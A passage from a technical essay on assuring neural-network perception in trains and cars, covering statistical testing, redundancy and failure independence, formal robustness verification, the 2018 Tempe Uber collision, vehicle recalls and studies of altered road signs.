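Their method first divides the possible input images into classes according to how the network processes them. In an earlier version of the analysis, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023), two images belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other without the network's output changing along the way. A photograph of a lorry on the track and a slightly brighter copy would probably share a class. The images that the network labels "obstacle" fall into several classes, separated by images that it labels "no obstacle". In the later version,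 the classes also depend on the type of obstacle and on whether the network's answer is right, so some classes consist entirely of missed obstacles.

The engineer then draws obstacle images at random from a large database until every known class has appeared at least once. Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem, after people who buy packets until they have a complete set of coupons. With ten equally common classes, it takes on average

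10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) ≈ 29

draws. Rare classes take much longer. A class that makes up one in 1,000 images needs 1,000 draws on average before it appears even once.

The test must also account for undiscovered classes. The engineer assumes that one more class exists, with probability p_u, and that the network misses every obstacle in it. If the draws so far would almost certainly have included such a class but didn't, p_u must be smaller than assumed. Peleska and colleagues add the upper limit on p_u to the estimated error probability for the known classes to get a cautious total.

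Peleska and colleagues argue that the division into classes is essential for showing that the tests exercised the whole network, which is also the aim of neuron coverage. The division also shows an engineer which classes have few images and high error rates. But it doesn't reduce the number of images needed to rule out an unknown class. The probability that n draws all miss a class of probability p_u is (1 − p_u)^n, the same expression that led to 3/n. Ruling out an unknown class whose probability is 10⁻⁴ still takes about 30,000 images.

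The random draws also come from a database, which may lack some obstacles that occur on the railway. If it contains no pictures of a cable drum on the track, no number of draws will show the engineer that the network misses cable drums. Gleirscher and colleagues explicitly assume that a suitable database is available. Goldman and Tsotsos would say that nobody can know whether a given database is suitable.

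### Six channels that must all fail

Peleska and colleagues don't need a very accurate classifier, because their design combines several. The basic module has two channels, each with its own camera and computer. One channel uses a CNN and the other uses conventional image processing or a differently trained network. If either channel detects an obstacle, the module reports one. Three such modules feed a final three-out-of-three voter, which lets the train continue only if all three report a clear track. The hazard therefore occurs only if all six channels miss the same obstacle.

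Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses an obstacle with probability 0.04. Published error rates at the time were no lower than 0.02, so this is a realistic figure for a single classifier. They also assume that the train meets an obstacle or badly degraded images twice in 24 hours. The calculation is then

```
one module:     0.04 × 0.04           = 0.0016
three modules:  0.0016³               ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁹
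hazard rate:    (2/24) × 4.1 × 10⁻⁹   ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour
```

The resulting hazard rate is about 300 times lower than the tolerable rate. A single module would have a hazard rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is 1,300 times the tolerable rate. The full model also includes faults in the sensors, the wiring and the voters, but these have little influence.

The design makes false alarms more likely, because any one of the six channels can stop the train. Suppose each channel wrongly reports an obstacle in one frame out of a million, independently of the others, and the train brakes for every report. At 10 frames a second, the train would stop unnecessarily about once every five hours. Filtering out reports that last only one frame would reduce these false stops but also delay the response to real obstacles.

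Peleska and colleagues combine channels, which avoids the enormous test sets that a direct demonstration would need. An engineer can check an error probability of 0.04 with a few thousand images. They then reach 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ by multiplying probabilities, which is valid only if the channels fail independently.

### What independence has to mean

If two channels each fail with probability 10⁻³ and their failures are independent, both fail together with probability 10⁻⁶. If instead a tenth of each channel's failures have a cause that also makes the other channel fail, such as an obstacle the same colour as the ballast, these shared failures alone have a probability of 10⁻⁴. The remaining failures coincide with a probability of less than 10⁻⁶, which is negligible in comparison. The second channel then reduces the probability of failure by a factor of about 10 instead of 1,000, and adding more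 channels with the same weakness barely reduces it further.

The effect on the freight train is even larger. If all six channels share a tenth of their misses, the probability that they all miss an obstacle is at least 0.004. At two encounters a day, the hazard rate is about 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, or 3,300 times the tolerable rate. To stay within the tolerable rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the probability of a joint miss must be below 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per encounter, so all six channels can share at most about 3 in 100,000 of their misses.

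Peleska and colleagues recognise that they must justify independence. For the hardware, they rely on separate cameras, processor boards and power supplies. Fog or a sandstorm could blind every camera at once, but they expect at least one channel to detect that its images have no recognisable shapes, and the train would then stop. This is plausible for dense fog but less convincing for light fog or dusk, when most of the scene is clear and only a distant person in dark clothes disappears.

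For the software, they define independence as reaching a result for different reasons. One channel might detect a car by its wheels and the other by its radiator grille. They propose using an explanation method to find the pixels that determined each channel's answer, then applying a chi-squared test for statistical dependence to the two sets of pixels. If the test finds dependence, the engineers retrain the network or change its structure.

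This is a sensible way to look for similar channels, but it can't establish the independence that the multiplication requires. Snow on a stranded car can hide both the wheels and the grille, so both channels can miss it even though they rely on different parts. A chi-squared test can also fail to detect a dependence, particularly a weak one, and here a dependence affecting 3 misses in 100,000 is too much. Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that the European railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy of this kind only as protection against random hardware faults.

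### How often networks make the same mistakes

Whether two classifiers fail together can be measured directly by running both on the same images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use a measure called error consistency:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is the share of images on which both classifiers are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. Two classifiers with 90% accuracy would agree in this sense on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of images by chance. If they actually agree on 92%, κ is 0.10/0.18 ≈ 0.56. Both are then wrong on 6% of the images, when independence would give 1%.

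Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann found that CNNs made remarkably similar errors even when their architectures differed, so a design with several networks may gain little independence from using different architectures. The consistency between the errors of CNNs and people was only slightly above chance. This suggests that a very different kind of system can fail on different images, which gives some support to using conventional image processing in the second channel. But the study used artificially altered pictures, such as silhouettes, and did not test conventional image processing.

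Later experiments with repeated training also allow a rough estimate of how often two networks misclassify the same images. Judging by their error rates and how often they disagreed, two ResNet-50s trained by D'Amour and colleagues were both wrong on at least 16% of ordinary ImageNet images. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 6%. By the same calculation, any two of Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks were both wrong on at least about 3% of the test images, compared with 0.3% if their errors were independent. In both cases, the two networks shared more than half of their errors.

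Those networks differed only in their random seeds, so the figures are probably too pessimistic for channels that differ by design. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared networks trained in many different ways and found that their errors became less correlated as the training methods diverged. Peleska and colleagues also suggest pairing a camera with radar, which would remove failures caused by darkness. But these measurements all involve shared error rates of several percent or more, whereas the freight train analysis allows only a few in 100,000.

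An engineer could detect a large dependence between two channels by counting the obstacles that both miss. With 10,000 recorded obstacles and an error probability of 0.04 per channel, the expected number is about 16 if the errors are independent. If the channels share a tenth of their misses, it is about 53, which is easy to distinguish from 16.

Demonstrating the tolerable rate for all six channels together, without assuming that they fail independently, is much harder. The 3/n bound requires about 2.5 million representative encounters with obstacles, with none missed by all six channels at once. At two encounters a day, this would take one train about 3,400 years, or a fleet of 1,000 trains about three and a half years. Drivers would have to be on board to stop the trains whenever the system failed.

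## Formal proofs of robustness

Testers can check a classifier on only some altered versions of an image, but a formal proof can cover every version within a stated distance of the original.

### The property

A network is locally robust at an image x if

label(x') = label(x) for every x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε

The distance ‖x' − x‖ is usually the largest change in any single colour value, so ε = 1 lets every value rise or fall by one brightness level. This already allows 3^3,072 versions of a CIFAR-10 image, a number with more than 1,400 digits. Certified robustness is the share of test images for which a proof shows that the label stays the same across all allowed versions.

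Like a metamorphic test, the definition compares the network's labels only with each other, so a proof doesn't show that those labels are right. A network that labelled everything "pedestrian" would have a certified robustness of 100%.

A proof also covers only the neighbourhood of the chosen image. If the same pedestrian takes one step to the left, many pixels change by far more than one level, so the new image lies outside the neighbourhood. Proofs about test images therefore give no direct guarantee for new scenes.

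### Bounding the margin

To prove robustness, a tool calculates bounds on the margin, the score of the current label minus the score of another class. If the margin for every other class is above 0 throughout the neighbourhood, the label cannot change there.

Take an image with only two pixels, x = (1, 0), let each pixel change by up to ε = 0.2, and suppose the network is

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 - x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
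margin = h1 - 0.5 × h2
```

At x itself, both units equal 1 and the margin is 0.5.

Interval bounds replace every number with a range. Here x1 lies in [0.8, 1.2] and x2 in [−0.2, 0.2], so x1 − x2 and x1 + x2 both lie in [0.6, 1.4]. Both are positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged. The margin is at least 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1 and at most 1.4 − 0.3 = 1.1. Because the lower limit is negative, these bounds don't prove robustness.

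The margin can never actually reach −0.1, because that would require both h1 = 0.6, which needs x1 = 0.8, and h2 = 1.4, which needs x1 = 1.2. The intervals don't record that both units depend on the same pixels.

Linear bounds keep it by expressing each unit as a formula in the pixels. Both ReLUs receive only positive numbers here, so

margin = (x1 − x2) − 0.5(x1 + x2) = 0.5·x1 − 1.5·x2

This lies between 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, which proves the label.

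Linear bounds become less exact when a ReLU's input can be either positive or negative. The tool then encloses the ReLU between two straight lines. For an input z between l < 0 and u > 0, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l). In the same network with x = (1, −1) and an exaggerated ε of 0.9, x1 − x2 is always at least 0.2, but x1 + x2 ranges from −1.8 to 1.8, so the upper line for h2 is 0.5(x1 + x2) + 0.9. Substituting this line into the margin gives a lower limit of −0.25, which is again inconclusive.

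Branch and bound divides the problem into cases:

- If x1 + x2 is negative or zero, h2 is 0 and the margin is x1 − x2, which is at least 0.2.
- If x1 + x2 is positive, the margin is 0.5·x1 − 1.5·x2, which is at least 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.2.

The margin is positive in both cases, so the proof is complete. If one case had remained undecided, the tool would have split it again at another unit. With 30 units whose sign is uncertain, there can be over a billion cases, so tools work with a time limit. A run can end with a proof, a counterexample (an image in the neighbourhood that gets a different label), or no answer.

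### How far the tools scale

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares such tools every year. The seventh edition took place in Lisbon in 2026, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give its goal as an objective comparison of the tools' scalability and speed. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe the previous edition, in which seven tools competed on 25 sets of problems. The best ones all combined linear bounds with branch and bound and ran on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had these results on image classifiers:

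| Images and networks | Weights per network | Cases | Proved | Counterexample | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, two ResNets | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet, one ResNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, two vision transformers | about 70,000 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Road signs, three binary networks | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 43 | 2 |

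The time limit was 100 seconds per case for the first three rows and 480 seconds for the road signs. The tool solved 64.5% of the CIFAR-100 cases and 87.5% of the TinyImageNet cases. The organisers of these problem sets had removed the cases that a simpler method could prove, so these shares are not the networks' certified robustness. However, the CIFAR-100 networks had been trained with the help of that simpler method, so an ordinary network of the same size would probably be harder to verify.

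VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its 18 cases allowed only one pixel to change, which leaves the tool much less to check than if all 150,528 colour values could change. The result does not show that the tool could handle a full neighbourhood for any photograph.

The road-sign networks, whose weights are mostly restricted to +1 and −1, are the most relevant to driving. Two of them labelled over 95% of German test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN proved robustness in none of the 45 cases, nine at each of five values of ε. Two cases remained undecided, and the other 43 had counterexamples, including at least seven of the nine at the smallest value, ε = 1. These counterexamples change stored pixels, which is easier than altering a real sign with stickers.

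The competition also included a shrunken version of the YOLO detector with input images 52 pixels square. The tool had to prove that at least one box would still contain the right object with enough confidence. α,β-CROWN proved this in 61 of 72 cases. This property is more useful for a car than a stable label for the whole image, but a distant pedestrian would barely be visible at this resolution.

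Progress has been faster on small networks with few inputs. One set of problems uses networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, which have 300 units and five inputs describing the aircraft's state. Some of the original proofs took days, and others never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 cases with a limit of 116 seconds per case.

### Rounding errors and false proofs

Computers round the result of almost every calculation, and different processors can round differently. If the true margin is very close to 0, the same image can be a counterexample on one machine and not on another. Kaulen and colleagues found such cases in 2025 and therefore scored the competition twice, once under a strict rule that accepted a counterexample only if it also worked on the organisers' machine, and once with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

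In the main part of the competition, six of the tools together gave 7 wrong answers under the strict rule and 58 with the tolerance, out of roughly 11,700 answers. α,β-CROWN gave none under either rule. These counts exclude the seventh tool, SobolBox, which relies on sampling and can't give real proofs.

The largest single change came from NNV, a tool that reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 cases. α,β-CROWN had found counterexamples for 29 of the 200, so the two tools' results must have conflicted on at least 19. Under the strict rule, none of NNV's results counted as wrong, while 19 did under the more tolerant rule. NNV can use a statistical method that handles larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the false results.

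Another set contained 50 cases with deliberately hidden counterexamples, so any reported proof had to be wrong. The tool CORA reported 18 proofs and NeuralSAT reported 12. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, though its team had designed the set.

A verifier is software and can contain faults, so an engineer should check important results with a second tool. Requiring the margin to exceed a small positive number, instead of 0, would also give some protection against rounding errors. Kaulen and colleagues hope that future competitions will require tools to produce proofs that another program can check.

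### Ten networks from ten seeds

The random seed barely affects a network's accuracy on ordinary test images, but it can greatly affect how much a tool can prove about its robustness. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small ResNets on MNIST and ten to detect frost in photographs of Mars. They ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images for each network, with a limit of five minutes per image. The table shows some of the results.

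| Images | ε | Average certified robustness | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 on the Mars images, partly because Le and Cao stopped training each network once it reached a fixed test accuracy (99.4% for MNIST and 84% for the Mars images).

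The 28.9-point spread may also overstate how much the networks differ in robustness. Between ε = 0.006 and 0.008, average certified robustness falls by about 30 points for every 0.001 increase in ε. A difference of about 0.001 (roughly a seventh) in the size of the change the networks tolerate could therefore produce most of the spread. Some networks may also be just as robust as others but harder to prove robust within five minutes.

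With 100 images, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 5 points if each proof succeeded or failed independently. The standard deviations on MNIST are far above this. On the Mars images, five of the six values of ε gave standard deviations between 4.9 and 6.3 points, so only the remaining one, at 11.8 points, is clearly larger.

Le and Cao then split the 100 images in half to see whether networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. On MNIST the correlation was at least 0.966, so the differences between the networks were real. Jordan found the opposite for accuracy, where lucky networks had almost no advantage on new images. On the Mars images the correlation ranged from 0.311 to 0.834, and with only ten networks the lower figure could easily be due to chance.

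One reply to these findings is that engineers prove properties of the network they deploy, so it doesn't matter what a different seed would have produced. Le and Cao answer that choosing the best of ten seeds after verification amounts to tuning on the test set, and that a large gain from a new seed gives little confidence that the network has learned the structure of the task.

The reply is right that a correct proof for one network remains correct however the other nine networks behave. Engineers can also avoid the tuning problem by choosing the seed on one set of images and measuring certified robustness on another. But the proofs hold only for the images in the test set. To estimate how often the network will be robust on new images, engineers still need a representative sample, which is hard to get. Proving robustness for each camera frame as it arrives isn't realistic if a single image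 can take minutes. If the engineers retrain the network, they have to repeat the proofs, and certified robustness may be much lower even if the accuracy is the same.

The findings are more troubling for research papers that compare training methods. Le and Cao looked at 11 papers that reported gains in certified robustness of 2 to 10 points, none with a confidence interval. Some of those gains could be due to a lucky seed. However, many of the papers used networks trained specifically for certified robustness, which Le and Cao did not, and the spread between seeds may be different for such networks. Le and Cao, who call their work preliminary, also tested only one small architecture and shrank the Mars photographs to 28 by 28 grey pixels.

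### Shifts, brightness and camera movement

A limit on the change in each pixel poorly describes how images change on a road. In the earlier example of a dark coat (brightness 10) against a pale wall (80), moving the edge by one pixel changes some values by 70, so a neighbourhood that includes the shifted image must have ε of at least 70. But changing each pixel by only 35 can make the coat and the wall the same grey (45). A classifier should not give every image in such a neighbourhood the same label, because some of them no longer show a person.

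Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018), in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, therefore defined robustness by the kind of change. Their method covers shifts, changes of scale, and changes of brightness and contrast, but not rotation. For brightness and contrast, every pixel value p becomes

μp + ν

where μ sets the contrast and ν the brightness. The network is robust if the label stays the same for all μ and ν within chosen limits. These two numbers describe the whole neighbourhood, however many pixels the image has.

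One method adds a transformation of the input to the network as an extra first layer and translates the extended network into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU needs one variable that is 0 or 1, depending on whether its input is positive. A solver then looks for values that give another class at least as high a score. If no solution exists, the network is robust to the transformation. The method is complete, so with enough time it always finds a counterexample if there is one.

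One test used a CNN with 1,481 units that labelled 93% of MNIST digits correctly. The solver had up to 200 seconds for each of 100 correctly labelled images, and it proved the network robust on almost none of them. For the smallest range of brightness and contrast changes, it settled all 100 cases and found only two robust. For shifts of up to one pixel in each direction, it settled five cases and found none robust.

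The result for shifts is less informative than it looks. There are only nine ways to shift an image by at most one whole pixel horizontally and vertically, so a tester could run the network on all nine. To include shifts by fractions of a pixel, the method also lets every pixel vary independently by an amount that Kouvaros and Lomuscio don't specify for the experiments. Some of the failures may come from this extra variation. The network was also small and fairly inaccurate, so a larger, more accurate one might have done better.

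The MetaRoom problems in the 2025 competition deal with the movement of a camera indoors. They use a detailed three-dimensional map to calculate how each pixel can change as the camera moves. The best tool solved all 100 cases and proved robustness in 97. But the movements were tiny, for example 10⁻⁵ metres (a hundredth of a millimetre), which a car at 50 km/h covers in less than a millionth of a second.

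Another approach replaces the camera with a generative network, which produces an image from a few numbers. In one competition problem, two of the numbers give an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway, and two more represent changes in the surroundings. A second network turns the image into a control command. Because the combined network has only four inputs, a tool can check whole ranges of positions at once, and several tools solved all 60 cases. The proof covers only images the generator can produce, so the engineer has to assume that these include everything relevant that a real camera might record, such as a wet taxiway.

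### Proofs about a whole controller

In their proof, Hsieh and colleagues replace the camera and the CNN with an envelope, a set of estimates that the perception system may return in a given situation. They show that the vehicle behaves safely whichever of these estimates it receives.

They applied this to a simulated electric car that uses a network called LaneNet to estimate its distance from the lane centre and its heading. They divided the possible positions and headings into cells and collected at least 300 simulated images for each. A linear regression on LaneNet's estimates gave the envelope's centre. They chose its radius to meet the safety requirement that the car's tracking error must not grow from one step to the next. This error combines the car's distance from the lane centre and its heading error. A solver found the smallest deviation from the envelope's centre that could violate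 the requirement, and they set the radius just below that value.

For example, suppose a simplified controller removes half of the estimated distance from the lane's centre at each step. If the car is really 1 metre off and the estimate is z metres, its new offset is 1 − z/2 metres. The car is no farther from the centre than before as long as z is between 0 and 4. If the network reports 90% of the true distance on average, the envelope is centred on 0.9 metres and its radius is just under 0.9 metres. But if the car is only 10 centimetres off, z must be between 0 and 0.4, and the radius shrinks to just under 0.09 metres.

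Hsieh and colleagues inserted the envelope into the code for the controller and the vehicle's motion. A program checker then confirmed that the tracking error doesn't grow if LaneNet's estimates always stay within the envelope.

The researchers measured how often the estimates fell within the envelope on further simulated images, but did not prove that they always do. In some cells, over 90% of the estimates were inside, and in others almost none. Many of the poor results occurred when the car was nearly centred and pointing straight ahead, where the envelope is so small that even a harmless error puts the estimate outside it. Dividing the positions into smaller cells improved the results, as did testing on only one type of road. A second study, of a farm robot that drives between rows of crops, had similar results.

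At 30 frames a second, a 90% rate still leaves about three estimates a second outside the envelope. Such an estimate doesn't necessarily make the car leave its lane, but the proof no longer applies to that step. Hsieh and colleagues also warn against reading the percentage as the probability that the system is safe, because they chose the mix of positions and conditions themselves. The simulated roads were all straight, and the lighting was either day or dawn. To use the proof for a real car, an engineer would also have to assume that the equations for the car's motion are accurate enough, and would need recordings from real roads to measure how often the network stays within the envelope.

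## Accidents and tests of products in service

Hsieh and colleagues tested the assumptions of their lane-keeping proof on simulated roads. Accident investigations and tests of cars on sale examine real machines, in which the classifier works with other sensors, a planner and often a driver. This evidence is more realistic, but the classifier's contribution to a failure is harder to identify.

### The Tempe collision

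On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h), with an employee at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data from Uber. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists the labels that the software gave the woman and the paths it predicted for her:

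| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

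The software predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions. It predicted that an object labelled "vehicle" or "bicycle" would continue along its lane, and it treated an object labelled "other" as stationary. Whenever the label changed, it discarded the earlier positions.

Those positions would have shown that the woman was moving sideways. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second crosses a 3.5-metre-wide lane in 2.5 seconds, but a single position is not enough to calculate speed. Even when a label lasted long enough to provide some history, the software predicted that what it had labelled a vehicle or bicycle would follow the adjacent lane and miss the car.

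Even the correct label might not have been enough, because the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from their speed if it kept labelling them as pedestrians. The NTSB report is not entirely consistent about why that label never appeared. One passage attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk, while another states that the software could identify pedestrians but did not assume they would cross there. If the second is right, the wrong labels remain unexplained. They may have arisen partly because a person pushing a bicycle resembles two of the classes.

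The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software sounded an alert and planned only a gentle slowdown, because Uber had designed it not to brake hard for a collision it couldn't avoid. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

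By then it was too late to stop within the software's limits anyway. The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and its increase to 5 m/s² each second, so full braking took 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car could still have stopped if it had started braking 2.5 seconds before impact, when it was about 48 metres from the point of collision and needed about 42 to stop. A correct prediction at that point could have prevented the collision, even with the label "bicycle".

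### Failures outside perception

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the drive, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. They also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of operators. A few months before the crash, the company had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one.

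Uber had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, to expect pedestrians to cross anywhere, and to brake without the delay. In Uber's own simulation, a later version labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped in time. The simulation tested all the changes together, so it doesn't show which would have been enough.

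It is unclear how much a camera CNN contributed to the failure. In the timeline, the first label came from radar and all the later ones came from lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The system combined camera, radar and lidar data to classify objects, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation. But the report's description of classification doesn't name a network architecture.

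In the forward camera's recording, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. A police officer who drove the same car towards the spot at night could make out a colleague in similar dark clothes from much farther away, at 637 feet (194 metres). The recording may also be darker than the images the software processed, so it can't show whether a better camera network could have recognised her sooner. The collision is good evidence that unstable labels are dangerous when later software depends on them, but it provides almost no evidence about how to design a CNN.

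### Recalls that name misclassification

In September 2025, the carmaker Rivian recalled 24,214 vehicles because the software for hands-free motorway driving "may fail to correctly identify a lead vehicle", according to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2025). Claims Journal (2025) reported that the recall followed an accident in which the system misclassified a slow vehicle and the driver failed to maintain control. The car was in stop-and-go traffic, according to TFLcar's *Rivian Recalls More Than 24,000 Vehicles to Address Highway Assist Software Malfunction*.

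This is an unusually direct official statement that a recognition error created a danger on the road, but it contains little that another engineer could use. NHTSA's description of the defect identifies the affected software versions, but not the sensor, the network or the label given to the slow vehicle. The network may not have been a CNN, and the fault may have been in software that processed its output.

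In 2026, Alphabet's Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis after six had driven past ramp-closure signs into motorway construction zones in Phoenix and seven had entered lanes under construction near San Francisco. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* quotes two possible causes from the recall notice, one or both of which may apply. The software may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or it may have failed to recognise the construction zone. The first would be a planning error and the second a perception error. Even the second might not involve a wrong label for any single object, because a construction zone consists of cones, signs and closed lanes that the software has to interpret together.

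Many recall notices describe only what the vehicle did. Another Waymo recall that year concerned software that could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on higher-speed roads. The software may have failed to recognise the water, or recognised it and responded wrongly, so the recall isn't evidence of misclassification.

### Altered road signs and cars on sale

Researchers can also look for recognition failures deliberately. In a physical attack, someone alters an object in front of the camera, such as a road sign, rather than the stored image. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial classification system. Its altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a car's system in real driving conditions. The test showed that a product could have this weakness, but it did not measure how common the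 weakness was.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from best-selling brands in the United States. One recognised only stop signs, two only speed-limit signs, and one both. On the roof of a car park, the researchers drove each car past signs altered by three methods from earlier papers, with two versions of each. The alterations were meant to prevent the car from detecting the sign at all. The researchers tested each of the 30 combinations of car, sign and alteration three times.

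All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. Two of the 30 combinations hid the sign in all three runs and the other 28 never did, a success rate of 6.7%. Both successes involved the stop sign and the same car, which recognised the altered speed-limit signs every time. The earlier papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% on networks other than those used to design the alterations.

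Wang and colleagues suggest that a memory for signs explains much of the gap. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an alteration has to work every time the car could recognise the sign, because the car stores a sign after a single detection.

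A simplified calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a car has n independent chances to recognise a sign, and an alteration fools it with probability p each time. Then

```
probability of hiding a real sign:        pⁿ
probability of creating a false sign:     1 − (1 − p)ⁿ
```

With p = 0.5 and n = 4, the first is about 6% and the second about 94%. Memory therefore makes a car less likely to miss a real sign but more likely to respond to a false one. Wang and colleagues did not test false signs on the four cars. They tested the three hiding methods on six research detectors. The average success rate was 39% by the usual measure and 13% after they allowed for memory.

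The results from the cars fit this explanation less well. The only car fooled by any alteration had a memory, while the car without a memory resisted all six alterations tested on it. Memory can't explain that difference, so the cars' networks or other software probably matter too. Wang and colleagues present memory only as a possible major factor, and they couldn't examine the networks because the manufacturers keep them secret.

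Two successes out of 30 are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 22% if the combinations were independent, but they are not fully independent because they share four cars. A combination that failed in three attempts might still work sometimes.

Speed may also have affected the results. The researchers drove at 5 mph, the limit in the car park, so a car took about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign. At 35 mph it would take about three seconds and have fewer chances to recognise the sign, so an alteration that failed in the car park might succeed on a road. The researchers also ran all the tests on sunny afternoons.

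Despite these limits, the study is a useful correction to the laboratory results, because Wang and colleagues measured whether the car registered the sign instead of counting errors on single frames. They did not test how often these cars mistake one sign for another.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

Public reports of failures are a highly selected sample. Investigators examine serious crashes, but when a car mislabels a pedestrian who is safely on the pavement, there is usually no public record. Recalls depend partly on the manufacturer's judgement. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V585* (2025), Rivian had already updated over 99% of the affected vehicles when it filed the report, and it knew of no injuries. If the company had treated the update as routine, outsiders might never have heard of the defect. Outsiders also do not know how many slow vehicles the software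 identified correctly, so they cannot calculate an error rate from the recall.

Even an engineer who had the network and the images from an accident would struggle to attribute the failure to the architecture, because another network with the same design but a different random seed might have recognised the pedestrian. The engineer would have to train several networks with and without the suspected design feature and compare how often they failed on similar scenes. In Tempe, investigators could identify the rule that discarded earlier positions because people had written it explicitly, but the weights that produced the wrong labels contain no such rule.

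A good accident record is equally hard to credit to the classifier. Waymo's data from 170 million miles of autonomous driving show it to be 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). This is a company's claim about its whole system. The probability that a missed pedestrian leads to a collision in any one encounter is

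m × b × c

where m is the probability that the classifier misses the pedestrian, b is the share of those misses that the rest of the system fails to correct, and c is the share of uncorrected misses that end in a collision. If m = 0.001, b = 0.01 and c = 0.1, the result is one in a million. A classifier that misses 100 times as many people gives the same result if the rest of the system fails to correct only one miss in 10,000. Accident-free distance can limit the product, given enough miles, but it can't separate the three factors. The miles may also come from several versions of the software, and a retrained classifier can behave differently from the one that earned the good record.

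Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the collision. In the previous 18 months, the company recorded 37 other crashes and incidents with its cars in autonomous mode, none of which involved a car hitting a pedestrian. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Because the operators could brake whenever the software failed to respond, the number of crashes doesn't show how the software had labelled those people.

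## Safety cases and certification rules

Regulators have to approve a braking system before it has an accident record. For conventional software, they rely partly on evidence from the design process, and some of that evidence isn't available for a CNN chosen by benchmark score.

### From requirement to code to test

DO-178C is the main software standard in aviation. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes the standard's core as a fully traceable lifecycle. Engineers link every requirement to a design decision, the decision to lines of code and the code to a test, and an inspector can follow the links in either direction.

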